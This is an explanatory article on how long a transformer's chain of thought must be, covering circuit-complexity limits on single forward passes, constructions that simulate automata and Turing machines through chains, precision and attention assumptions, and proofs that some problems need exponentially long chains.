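# How Long a Chain of Thought Must Be: Computational Complexity and Exponentially Long Reasoning

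## What a chain of thought is and how its length is measured

A chain of thought is the text that a large language model writes between reading a question and giving its answer. It may hold sums, deductions, false starts or the running state of a calculation, and the model reads each piece back as it writes the next. Writing each piece takes computation and makes more computation possible. Computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory they require, can therefore bound how long the chain must be for a given kind of problem.

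For some problems, the chain of thought must grow exponentially with the length of the question, so it soon becomes too long for any computer to produce. But people use the phrase "needs an exponentially long chain" for at least three different situations, and the evidence for them varies a great deal. To tell them apart, we need to know how language models compute and what "long" means.

### One token per forward pass

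Almost all large language models are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017. A transformer turns each token, which is a word or fragment of a word, into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position in the text collect information from earlier positions, and a small network then transforms what each position has collected. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the last position to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. This run through the network is called a forward pass. The software then picks a token based on the scores, appends it to the text, and runs the network again.

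Engineers fix the number of layers, L, when they design the model. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, treat L as a constant while the length of the input varies freely. A longer question gives a forward pass more positions and many more pairs of positions to compare, but no more layers. The model computes all positions in a layer at the same time, using only results from the layer below. Information therefore travels at most L steps within one pass, as He, Fan and colleagues (2026) put it in *Ceiling of a Task*.

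This matters for tasks where each step depends on the one before. Suppose a question lists n instructions for rearranging five cups and asks for the final order. Following the instructions one at a time takes n steps in a row. A faster method combines neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, so 1,024 instructions take only ten rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with n, while L is fixed.

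A chain of thought raises this limit. The model writes down the order of the cups after the first instruction, reads it back, applies the second instruction, and continues, so each pass has only one easy step to do. A model with L layers that writes T tokens before its answer can run a computation of up to L × (T + 1) layers in sequence, so 100 layers and 1,000 tokens give about 100,000. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that chains help mainly because the cap on serial steps rises with T instead of being fixed by the model's depth.

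### From scratchpads to trained reasoning

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, suggested that language models failed at long addition partly because they had to do it in a single pass, with the same amount of computation however hard the sum. They trained models to write the working first, in a "scratchpad". For 29 + 57, the first line of the scratchpad is the sum with a carry of 0. The second has a 6 and a carry of 1, with 2 + 5 still to add, and the third has the finished 86. The training sums had one to eight digits. On sums of nine and ten digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely, while models with one did better the larger they were. The method also helped a model with 137 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) predict the output of short synthetic Python programs. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was 41.5% with a scratchpad and 20%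 without.

Soon afterwards Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect without any training. They put eight worked examples in the prompt, each with the reasoning written out before the answer. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The model then wrote out its own steps for a new question. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, this more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models. Models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters wrote fluent chains that made no sense, and their accuracy did not improve.

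In one control experiment, Wei and colleagues tested whether a chain of thought helps only because it adds computation. They had models write a row of dots before the answer, as many as there were characters in the equation needed to solve the problem, and accuracy stayed at about the level of no chain at all. This is unsurprising given the account of depth above. A dot is the same whatever the model has worked out so far, so it carries no intermediate result into the next pass, and the dots add parallel computation but no depth.

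He and colleagues proved more generally that if a finished chain is replaced with filler, or with anything else that doesn't depend on the chain's contents, the model can do no better than some computation of fixed depth. They also erased the chains of open reasoning models on two mathematics benchmarks, AIME and MATH-500, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Nobody knows how well a fixed-depth computation could do on those benchmarks, so the experiment shows that these particular models depend on their chains, but not that any model would have to.

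In the early work, people supplied the pattern for the steps. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) describes a model, o1, that learned to use its chain through reinforcement learning, in which a training program rewards some outputs over others. Its performance kept improving as it spent longer on a question. OpenAI gave few details of the training, but DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gave many more. For each question, the training program sampled 16 responses, checked the final answers automatically, and adjusted the weights to favour responses that scored above the group's average. The reward depended on the correctness of the answer and the layout of the response. It did not depend on the quality of the reasoning. Responses still grew longer over the run, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Partway through,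 the developers raised the limit on response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both length and accuracy jumped.

The length of a chain in a modern model depends partly on training and on limits that its developers chose. Users can often change it too. OpenAI's sample code for GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, includes a setting for reasoning effort. The observed length is not a good measure of how many steps a problem requires, because a model can write more steps than the problem needs or stop too soon.

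### Counting tokens

For theory, chain length has to be a function rather than a single number, because harder questions of the same kind may need longer chains. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, define it like this. Let f be the function that takes a text and returns the model's next token, and let a dot mean joining texts together. Then

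f⁰(x) = x, and fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)).

Each application of the model appends one token to the text so far. For a question x of n tokens, the model is given t(n) such steps, where t(n) is the length of the chain, and the last token it produces is its answer.

Tokens and reasoning steps are different units, and the number of tokens per step can grow with the size of the problem. School addition takes one step per digit, so going from 10-digit to 20-digit numbers doubles the steps. But the 2021 scratchpad copies out all the remaining digits on every line. Adding two n-digit numbers in that layout takes about 1.5 × n × (n + 1) digits of working, so the text nearly quadruples, from 165 digits at n = 10 to 630 at n = 20. A more compact layout would avoid this, so a token count always depends on the layout as well as the method.

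Commercial systems hide much of the chain from users. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, users of its programming interface cannot see the reasoning tokens, but these tokens still take up space in the context window (the text the model can handle at once), and users are charged for them.

The input length n is the number of symbols in the question, and a large number can be written in few symbols. The number in "Count to 1,000,000" has only seven digits, but the answer has a million items. Each additional digit multiplies the work by ten, so the work of counting grows exponentially with the length of the input, though only linearly with the number itself.

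### How fast different functions grow

Polynomial growth means growth like n², n³, or another fixed power of n. Exponential growth means growth like 2ⁿ, which doubles each time n increases by one.

| n | n² | n³ | 2ⁿ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 400 | 8,000 | 1,048,576 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 64,000 | 1,099,511,627,776 |

At n = 10 the last two columns are almost equal. At n = 40, a model writing 100 tokens a second would need about eleven minutes for n³ tokens and roughly 350 years for 2ⁿ. Under DeepSeek's later limit of 65,536 tokens, a chain of n² tokens fits up to n = 256, one of n³ tokens up to n = 40, and one of 2ⁿ tokens only up to n = 16, or n = 17 if the limit were doubled.

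The labels describe growth for large n, though, and small cases can look quite different. The exponential function 1.01ⁿ is only about 1.5 at n = 40. A polynomial with a large exponent can be impractical even for small n.

Complexity theory also usually considers the worst case. A problem requires exponentially many steps in the worst case if, at each large length, some inputs require that many, though the rest may be easy. Daniel Hsu, a machine-learning researcher at Columbia University, noted in Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* that a transformer may still handle special cases of a problem well even when there is a proof that no transformer solves it perfectly. Results about typical inputs are harder to prove. He and his colleagues give one for a version of the cups puzzle in which the rearrangements are chosen at random from a set of 60.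 For long enough lists, a model without a chain does no better than guessing, with about one chance in 60 of being right. This result depends on an unproven conjecture of a kind common in this subject.

### Complexity classes and the limit without a chain

A complexity class is the set of problems that a given amount of some resource is enough to solve. Five of them matter here.

| Class | What is enough to solve the problem | Example |
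|---|---|---|
| TC0 | a threshold circuit of constant depth and polynomial size | multiply two n-digit numbers |
| P | polynomial time | given a logic circuit and its inputs, find its output |
| NP | polynomial time to check a proposed solution | satisfiability (SAT): can some choice of true and false values make a given logical formula true? |
| PSPACE | polynomial memory, however long it takes | SAT as a game: two players take turns setting the variables; can the first always make the formula true? |
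| EXPTIME | exponential time | on an n × n chessboard, can White force a win from a given position? |

The chess example assumes rules that put no limit on the length of a game. Each class contains the ones above it. Most computer scientists believe that all five are different, but most of these differences are unproven. P is known to be smaller than EXPTIME. Whether P equals NP is the most famous open question in the field, and Kolaitis and Sengupta note that even whether TC0 equals P is unknown.

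Of the five classes, TC0 is the most important for transformers. A TC0 circuit is a network of AND, OR, NOT, and majority gates, where a majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. The circuit's depth, the longest path from an input to the output, stays constant as the input grows. A circuit for a million input bits has no more levels than one for a hundred, although it may have many more gates at each level. A computer with enough parallel processors can solve any TC0 problem in a fixed number of rounds.

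This description closely resembles a forward pass. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer that answers immediately, and whose internal numbers have about log n bits of precision, can only solve problems in TC0. The proof replaces every operation in a layer with a small circuit. Attention is the hard part because it averages up to n numbers at once, but majority gates can do this in constant depth. The number of layers is fixed, so the circuit for the whole transformer also has constant depth.

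Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, showed that this limit holds even when the precision of the arithmetic, measured in bits, grows polynomially with the input length. Li and colleagues showed that a fixed number of bits, which is closer to real hardware, confines the model to an even smaller class, one without majority gates.

TC0 is powerful enough to include multiplication and division of very long numbers. Evaluating formulas such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1) is probably outside TC0 when they can be of any size and nesting, but nobody has proved this. The theorem that a transformer without a chain stays within TC0 therefore implies that it cannot evaluate every formula, or solve every instance of SAT, only if those problems lie outside TC0. At least one impossibility result needs no such conjecture. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that computing the permanent of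 a matrix, a relative of the determinant, lies outside the version of TC0 in Chiang's theorem.

The theorem applies to exact solutions at sufficiently large n, so a big model may still solve all the small cases. The theorem can also overestimate what trained transformers can do without a scratchpad. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that they seem to need one even for some problems inside TC0, such as multiplication.

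### Three meanings of "exponentially long"

Sometimes the answer itself is exponentially long. Solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the full list of moves grows exponentially with n. This length has little to do with difficulty, since each move may be easy to find. Strictly speaking, the tokens in the list belong to the answer rather than to the chain of thought. A request for a program that prints the moves would have a short answer.

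Other problems have a one-word answer that provably takes exponential time to find. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved this for chess on an n × n board in 1981. Such results also limit how short a chain of thought can be, because Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that an ordinary step-by-step computer (formally, a Turing machine) can reproduce whatever a transformer does with t(n) tokens of chain in about t(n)² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. If a problem needs at least 2ⁿ steps on such a computer, then t(n)² + n² must be at least about 2ⁿ, so t(n) must be at least about 2ⁿᐟ². At n = 40, this means at least about a million tokens, compared with a trillion steps for the computer. The bound on chain length is weaker than the bound on time, but it is still exponential and doesn't depend on any conjecture.

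For problems like SAT, the answer is again a single word, but the need for exponentially long chains is only a conjecture. Trying every combination of values for n variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. No known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case, but one might exist. If P equals NP, chains of polynomial length are enough for SAT. A proof that P and NP differ would rule out polynomial chains, but not chains whose length grows at a rate between polynomial and exponential. Claims that SAT needs exponentially long chains therefore usually rest on a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, which states roughly that the worst cases of SAT take exponential time. Problems in PSPACE are in a similar position, since nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P. Experts tend to find these conjectures very plausible and may well be right, but the conjectures are unproven, unlike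 the claim about chess.

### What a model can express, learn and show

All these proofs concern what a transformer can express, meaning whether some setting of its weights would do the task. Real models get their weights from training, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) stresses that expressibility does not imply learnability, so the right weights may exist without training finding them. A model that has learned a method also may not use it when asked. The largest models that Wei and colleagues tested solved more than twice as many GSM8K problems when the prompt included worked examples, even though their weights were the same.

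Impossibility results carry over from the first of these levels to the others. If no setting of the weights can solve a problem with a short chain, then no training or prompting will make a model do so. A proof that a chain must have a certain length therefore covers every trained model that fits the proof's assumptions. Positive results do not carry over. A theorem that chains of polynomial length are enough for every problem in P guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that any actual model has them. A model's failure in an experiment with a chain of 10,000 tokens does not establish that the problem needs a longer one, because the model may have been badly trained or badly prompted.

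## What a chain of a given length can compute

A Turing machine is a formal model of a step-by-step computer. It has a finite set of internal states and one or more tapes, which are rows of cells that each hold one symbol. A head sits over one cell of each tape. At every step, the machine reads the symbols under its heads, and a fixed table determines its next state, the symbols it writes, and the direction each head moves. A Turing machine can run ordinary programs with at most a polynomial increase in the number of steps.

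Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if a Turing machine solves a problem in t(n) steps, where t(n) is at most polynomial, then some transformer solves it with t(n) tokens of chain and then writes the output. Every known polynomial-time algorithm therefore gives an upper bound on the chain length needed. For example, if a Turing machine can solve a problem in n² steps, a chain of n² tokens is enough.

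### Parity by hand

The simplest case is a finite automaton, which reads its input once from left to right and stores only its current state. To determine whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s (its parity), an automaton needs two states, "even" and "odd". A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged. A set of strings that some finite automaton can recognise is called a regular language.

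On the input 1011, the transformer writes the starting state and then one more state for each bit:

| Chain token | Previous state | Bit read | State written |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | even |
| 2 | even | first bit, 1 | odd |
| 3 | odd | second bit, 0 | odd |
| 4 | odd | third bit, 1 | even |
| 5 | even | fourth bit, 1 | odd |

One more pass turns the last state into the answer. The previous state is always easy to find, because it is the token the model has just written. Finding the right input bit is harder. To write token 4, the model must attend only to the third bit.

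An attention head can count indirectly, by averaging. Suppose it spreads its weight evenly over a marker at the start of the text and the states before the current one, and averages a value that is 1 at the marker and 0 elsewhere. With the marker and two earlier states, the average is 1/3. The same method gives the j-th input bit the number 1/j. To find the third bit of a four-bit input, the model then has to match 1/3 against 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4.

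Multiplying the numbers would not work. An attention score is a product of something computed at one position (the query) and something computed at another (the key), so the largest key, 1, would win every time. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with what they call a layer-norm hash. It turns a number x into the list (x, 1, −x, −1) and applies layer normalisation, a standard operation in transformers that here rescales the list to length one. The score for a query q and a key k is then

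(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1)),

which equals 1 when q = k and is smaller otherwise. For the query 1/3, the four input bits score 0.894, 0.990, 1 and 0.997. Under hard attention only the highest score counts, so the head returns exactly the third bit. A small network inside the transformer then applies the automaton's table.

The same construction works for every finite automaton. An automaton that tracks the five cups in the earlier puzzle needs 120 states, one for each possible order, but the chain still has only one token per instruction, plus one for the starting order.

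### Storing a tape in a text that only grows

A transformer can only add to the end of its text, so it simulates a Turing machine, which can overwrite cells, by recording changes to the tape instead of the tape itself. Each token stands for one step and specifies the new state, the symbols written and the moves of the heads. Any given machine has finitely many such combinations, so a finite vocabulary is enough.

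To recover the symbol under a head, Kolaitis and Sengupta explain, the model adds up the past moves to find the current cell, finds the latest step at which the head was there, and reads off what the machine wrote. Suppose that a machine with one work tape has taken these five steps:

| Step | Cell | Symbol written | Move |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | right |
| 2 | 1 | B | right |
| 3 | 2 | C | left |
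| 4 | 1 | D | left |
| 5 | 0 | E | right |

The head is now over cell 1. The machine wrote there twice, and the current symbol is the later one, D.

Attention computes averages rather than sums, so a token at position i obtains its cell number x divided by i. If steps 2 and 4 are at positions 12 and 14 of the text, cell 1 appears as 1/12 at step 2 and 1/14 at step 4. The layer-norm hash removes this difference. The token also computes 1/i, and the model normalises the list (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i), which cancels the common factor 1/i and leaves a list that depends only on x. A query for cell 1 then scores 0.707 against cell 0, exactly 1 against cell 1, and 0.949 against cell 2, wherever the tokens are.

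Steps 2 and 4 still tie. Merrill and Sabharwal break the tie by subtracting a small penalty that shrinks with position, so attention selects the latest write. The penalty must be smaller than the gap between a match and a near miss, which can be as small as about 1/(2i⁴). They build a small enough penalty from differences between 1/i, 1/(i−1), 1/(i−2) and 1/(i−3), all of which attention can compute. If the head has never visited the cell, the list attention returns will not match the query, and the model treats the cell as blank.

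The model now has the state and all the symbols it needs, so it looks up the next step in the machine's table and writes it as the next token. The complete tape never appears in the text. Each forward pass reconstructs only the cells under the heads.

### Logarithmic, linear and polynomial chains

A chain of about log n tokens, or around 20 tokens for an input of a million, adds little or nothing. Merrill and Sabharwal show this by simulating the transformer on a Turing machine with little memory. The machine stores the chain written so far, which takes about t(n) cells for a chain of t(n) tokens, and recomputes the forward pass from scratch to find each new token. A forward pass is in TC0, and every problem in TC0 can be solved with logarithmic memory, so each pass needs only about log(n + t(n)) more cells, which the machine can reuse. The total is about t(n) + log n cells. For a logarithmic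 chain, this is logarithmic memory, and the class of problems solvable with that much memory is called L. Most researchers believe that L does not include the problem of deciding whether one can get from one point to another in a network of one-way streets.

Li and colleagues give a tighter argument. There are only 2ᵀ possible chains of T binary tokens. If T is c × log₂ n, that is nᶜ chains, a polynomial number. A circuit can therefore check every possible chain in parallel and select the one whose tokens all match what the model would have written. This adds only a fixed number of levels to the circuit, so a transformer with a logarithmic chain stays within TC0, just like a transformer with no chain.

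Linear chains are enough to recognise every regular language, including the one for five cups. Most complexity theorists believe that this language lies outside TC0, because they conjecture that TC0 is smaller than NC1, a class of problems that includes evaluating logical formulas. If the conjecture is right, linear chains add computational power. By the memory argument, however, they cannot solve anything that requires more than linear memory. And because a transformer with a linear chain can be simulated in roughly quadratic time, as described earlier, linear chains cannot recognise all context-free languages unless a nearly quadratic algorithm for doing so exists. These languages describe nested structures such as the syntax of programming languages, and the fastest known algorithms for recognising them take about n^2.37 steps in the general case.

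With about n² tokens, a transformer can solve the one-way street problem by searching the network. If the chain's length can be any polynomial in n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. The Turing machine construction shows that they can solve every problem in P, and the time simulation shows that they can't solve any others. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, this was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. But the best algorithms for some problems in P take n⁵ steps or more, and Merrill and Sabharwal expect that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes will often be intractable in practice.

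### Chains that resemble ordinary working

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied chains that look like the working in a mathematics exercise, unlike those that simulate a Turing machine. They considered arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations, with all numbers taken modulo a fixed prime so that each number is a single token.

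For arithmetic, the chain copies out the expression again and again, carrying out one operation each time:

(9 − 4) × (1 + 8 ÷ 4) = 5 × (1 + 8 ÷ 4) = 5 × (1 + 2) = 5 × 3 = 15

Feng and colleagues proved that a transformer with five layers and five attention heads per layer can write such a chain for expressions of any given length, without growing wider as the length increases. For linear equations, where the chain eliminates one variable at a time, four layers are enough. Assuming again that TC0 is smaller than NC1, a transformer of fixed depth that solves either problem without a chain would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem.

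These chains are polynomial in length but not especially short. An expression with 100 operators takes 100 lines and, because of the copying, roughly 10,000 tokens. A system of m equations in m variables takes on the order of m³ tokens.

Their most general result concerns dynamic programming, a method that breaks a problem into overlapping subproblems and solves each once. A typical example is edit distance, the lowest total weight of the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into another. The algorithm fills in a table in which each entry depends on at most three earlier entries. For two strings of 20 characters, the table has 21 × 21 = 441 entries. A transformer of fixed depth and width can write out such a table entry by entry if the number of subproblems is polynomial and a small network can approximate the rule for computing each entry. In this proof, the model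 outputs each entry as a list of numbers, not as text.

The dynamic programming result covers less than the theorem about P, but it is closer to practice in some ways. It assumes softmax attention, which real models use, and the chain follows a textbook algorithm. Feng and colleagues also trained three-layer models to write chains for arithmetic, linear equations and two dynamic programming problems, and the models were almost always right on problems of the sizes they were trained on. Models with three to five layers that had to answer directly mostly scored below 60%.

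### One token per logic gate

Li and colleagues simulate circuits instead of Turing machines. Each token in their chain is the output of one gate. For example, if a circuit computes "x₂ AND NOT x₁", the first chain token is NOT x₁, and the second is the AND of that token and x₂. For the input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, the chain is 1, 1. Once a gate's value is in the text, the next forward pass can read it at the bottom layer, so a transformer with few layers can evaluate a circuit of any depth. A circuit with T gates takes about T tokens.

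In this construction, the transformer stores the description of the circuit in its position encoding, a list of numbers that it adds to each token to mark its place in the text. At each place in the chain, the encoding specifies the type of the next gate and where to find that gate's inputs. Inputs of different lengths need different circuits, so they need different transformers.

This makes the model nonuniform. With chains of polynomial length, it solves exactly the problems in P/poly, those that circuits of polynomial size can solve when each input length may have its own circuit. P/poly contains all of P and also some problems that no computer program can solve. Suppose the input is a row of n ones, and the question is whether the n-th program on some fixed list ever stops running. There is only one input of each length, so the circuit for that length can have the answer built in, although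 no general method exists for finding these circuits. If a single program must generate the transformer's weights from n in a reasonable time, Li and colleagues show that the model solves exactly the problems in P, which agrees with Merrill and Sabharwal.

Nonuniformity is less artificial than this example suggests, since developers tend to build larger models for longer inputs. But a model with a separate set of position encodings for each length cannot handle lengths it has never encountered.

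Li and colleagues also studied transformers whose internal vectors can grow polynomially in length with n, and whose numerical precision can grow logarithmically. With a chain of T tokens, such transformers are exactly as powerful as circuits of about T + 1 gates in which each gate can solve a TC0 problem. One token can therefore do far more than one step of a Turing machine, which suggests that some chains could need far fewer tokens than the algorithms they replace need steps.

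### Precision, attention and normalisation

The theorems above make different assumptions about the transformer's internals, and these affect both the length of the chain and how closely the results apply to real models.

Precision matters because the model has to tell positions apart. In the layer-norm hash, a query for tape cell 100 scores 1 against cell 100 and about 0.999999995 against cell 101. Numbers just below 1 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic are about 0.00000006 apart, so rounding makes the two scores equal and the lookup fails. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, rounding the scores makes even cells 4 and 5 indistinguishable. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, warn that rounding can break constructions of this kind at short context lengths even with 32 bits. Limited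 precision also affects counting. Li and colleagues point out that bfloat16 has no number between 256 and 258, so a model that uses it cannot spread its attention evenly over 257 tokens.

Merrill and Sabharwal avoid this by letting the number of bits grow in proportion to log(n + t(n)), which is why their theorem covers only polynomial running times. The logarithm of n³ is three times log n, but the logarithm of 2ⁿ is n, so a chain of 2ⁿ steps needs a number of bits proportional to the length of the input. For n = 40, the hash needs about 65 bits to separate neighbouring cells near cell n³ = 64,000, and about 161 bits near cell 2⁴⁰. The idea behind the construction still works for exponential chains, but it requires much more precise arithmetic than a number of bits proportional to log n allows.

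The type of attention also matters. Merrill and Sabharwal use hard attention, which averages over the positions with the highest score and ignores the rest. Real models use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight and higher-scoring positions more. Multiplying all the scores by a large number makes softmax behave almost like hard attention. But when the gap between scores is as small as it is for cells 100 and 101, guaranteeing that the attention weights are right to within 1% in a text of 1,000 tokens requires a factor of about 2.5 billion. The required factor grows with the length of the text, so no fixed set of model parameters works for all lengths.

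Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, proved that a fixed transformer with softmax attention can simulate any Turing machine if its position encodings depend on the distance between tokens. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that simulating t steps of the machine this way takes a chain whose length is exponential in t. This length comes from the simulation method and is not evidence that the problem is hard, since other constructions simulate Turing machines with far fewer tokens.

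Brösamle and Eckstein encode positions in binary, using many coordinates that are each −1, 0 or 1. This keeps attention scores far enough apart that softmax attention works even with heavy rounding. To find the latest write to a cell, their transformer does a binary search that uses one layer for each bit of the position. Depth and width therefore grow with the logarithm of the running time, but bfloat16 is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens, which would cover a chain of 2ⁿ tokens up to about n = 126.

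| Construction | Attention | Bits per number | Size of the model | Tokens for t machine steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | hard | about log t | fixed | about t |
| Li and colleagues | softmax | fixed | parameters grow slightly faster than t | about t log t |
| Jiang and colleagues | softmax | about t | fixed | exponential in t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | softmax | about log log t | depth and width grow like log t | about t |

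Each construction avoids one kind of growth by accepting another. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) keeps both the precision and the number of parameters fixed. Its transformer reads only the most recent part of its text, a window about as long as the memory s(n) that the Turing machine uses. The model treats this window as a queue, reading at the front and writing at the back. It may have to go through the whole queue to simulate each step of the machine, so the chain grows to about t(n) × s(n) tokens.

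An experiment by Brösamle and Eckstein suggests which assumptions are closer to real training. They trained small transformers to imitate a standard search algorithm for Sudoku puzzles. With six layers, the models did badly on the longer chains when training included chains of up to 16,384 tokens. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic made almost no difference, but adding two layers fixed the problem. This result is more consistent with a theory in which the model's size grows than with one in which its precision grows, though it comes from only one task.

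Normalisation is a smaller problem. In a standard transformer, layer normalisation rescales the whole list of numbers at a position, but the layer-norm hash needs to rescale only four of them. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore assume a slightly more general version, in which the model can select part of the list before normalising. Li and colleagues don't need this because they can encode all their numbers as balanced pairs of 1 and −1, which ordinary layer normalisation leaves unchanged.

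All these assumptions apply to the results about what transformers can do. The limits that Merrill and Sabharwal prove on chains of a given length hold with or without hard attention and the modified normalisation.

### Prompts as programs

In Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, the Turing machine's transition table is built into the weights, so each problem needs its own transformer. In practice, people give one language model many tasks by changing the prompt. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and it shall be given* that one fixed transformer can compute every computable function, given the right prompt for each.

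The prompt is a program in a small programming language. The program works on two tapes of 0s and 1s, called A and B. It can move a head left or right, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction if the current cell holds a particular bit, or stop. A separate token for every possible jump destination would make the vocabulary infinite, so the prompt encodes the distance of each jump as a string of plus or minus signs. A jump back over twelve instructions, for example, contains twelve minus signs. The language needs only 23 tokens.

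The transformer runs the program by writing down each instruction it carries out and whether the condition of each jump was met. From this record it can compute the contents of both tapes and the next instruction, again using normalisation to undo the averaging in attention. The input goes into the text in the same form, as if earlier instructions had written it onto tape A.

Turing machines translate efficiently into this language. A two-tape machine with ten non-halting states becomes a program of 271 instructions, and the chain's length is proportional to the machine's running time. For machines with more than two tapes, the length grows to about t(n) × log t(n), because the fixed transformer has to simulate all the tapes on two. As in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the transformer uses hard attention, and the number of bits grows with log(n + t(n)).

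Qiu and colleagues also rule out some ways such a theorem could be true but trivial. The prompt is finite and the same for all inputs, so it cannot be a list of answers. The steps that turn the input into tokens and extract the answer from the chain run in linear time, which is too little time for them to do the main computation themselves.

The result parallels a classic fact about computers, that one machine can run any program. But the prompts are written in machine code, which Qiu and colleagues chose the weights to execute. The theorem doesn't imply that existing models such as GPT could follow these prompts, or that prompts in English would have the same effect.

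### Why these are existence proofs

In every construction here, people worked out the weights by hand or wrote a program to compute them, rather than training the model. Brösamle and Eckstein built a compiler that turns a Turing machine into a working transformer and checked the results on random machines, so such transformers can run in practice. The proofs don't show whether training would find similar weights.

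Some claims about universal computation are also weaker than they sound. Calling a machine "Turing-complete" normally means that one fixed system, handling inputs of all lengths, can compute everything computable. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the published proofs establish this only for a family of systems, in which longer inputs get a model with more precision or a longer context window, and that such proofs are better read as statements about resources. This objection has little effect on the results on chain length, which are already statements about resources. But a theorem that calls transformers Turing-complete does not by itself show that a deployed model, with its fixed precision and limited context window, is a universal computer.

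Finally, a construction that shows a chain of some length is enough doesn't rule out a shorter one. To decide whether most of n bits are 1, a Turing machine has to read more than half of them, so it takes more than n/2 steps, and simulating it produces a chain that grows with n. But a transformer with enough precision can average all the bits in one forward pass, so it needs no chain.

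## Which problems need exponentially long chains

Proving that a problem needs a long chain means ruling out every transformer with a shorter chain, including designs nobody has thought of. Complexity theorists do this indirectly. An ordinary computer can simulate a transformer, so if a short chain could solve the problem, the computer could solve it quickly too. A problem that no computer can solve quickly therefore needs a long chain.

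### From running time to chain length

Merrill and Sabharwal describe a Turing machine that simulates a transformer by keeping two growing records, one of the key at each position in the text and one of the value, the information that attention passes on. To produce the next token, the machine scores every key against the current query and adds up the values, weighted by their scores. With n input tokens and t chain tokens, there are n + t forward passes, and each attends to at most n + t positions, so the machine handles at most (n + t)² pairs, which grows like n² + t². Each pair takes a few sums and products of numbers with about log(n + t) bits, which adds only logarithmic factors to the running time.

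This is why a problem that takes at least 2ⁿ steps needs a chain of at least about 2ⁿᐟ² tokens. For n = 100, that is about 10³⁰ steps and at least about 10¹⁵ tokens, which a model writing 100 tokens a second would need some 360,000 years to produce. This calculation ignores constant factors, which are large because one forward pass of a big model carries out around a trillion operations. Including them would lower the figure for n = 100, but going from n = 100 to n = 200 multiplies the bound by about 10¹⁵, so the constants matter little for larger n.

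*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler conversion. It assumes that a forward pass takes about n² steps and divides the running time by n². For a problem that needs 2ⁿ steps, this would give a bound of nearly 2ⁿ tokens. But each pass also has to read the chain written so far, so the assumption fails once the chain is much longer than the question, and the safe bound for exponential chains is the square root of the running time.

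Problems that need exponential memory give a stronger result. Merrill and Sabharwal's other simulation uses about t + log n cells of memory, where t is the chain's length. Because t is not squared, the chain must have about as many steps as the problem needs memory cells. In 1972 Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer found that one such problem is deciding whether two text-search patterns match exactly the same texts, when the patterns may use a shorthand for writing part of the pattern twice in a row.

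In the other direction, exponentially long chains are enough for every problem in EXPTIME. Xia, Luo and colleagues (2025) state in *Rethinking the Unsolvable* that transformers with such chains solve exactly the problems in that class, where the exponent can be any polynomial in n. As with the earlier constructions, the arithmetic must become more precise as the chain grows.

### Games that take exponential time

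Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that computers can solve more problems when they have substantially more time. This result, the time hierarchy theorem, implies that some problems need exponential time. The proof uses the problem of deciding whether a program of n symbols, given its own text as input, answers "no" within 2ⁿ steps.

One such problem is deciding whether a program, given its own text, answers "no" within 2ⁿ steps. Running the program for 2ⁿ steps settles the question, and no program can always answer it correctly in fewer. Suppose some program Q could, and Q is run on its own text. If Q answers "no", it has done so within the limit, so the right answer was "yes". If Q answers "yes", it has not answered "no", so the right answer was "no". Q is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. A transformer therefore needs at least about 2ⁿᐟ² tokens to answer this question,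 and the proof does not depend on any unproven conjecture.

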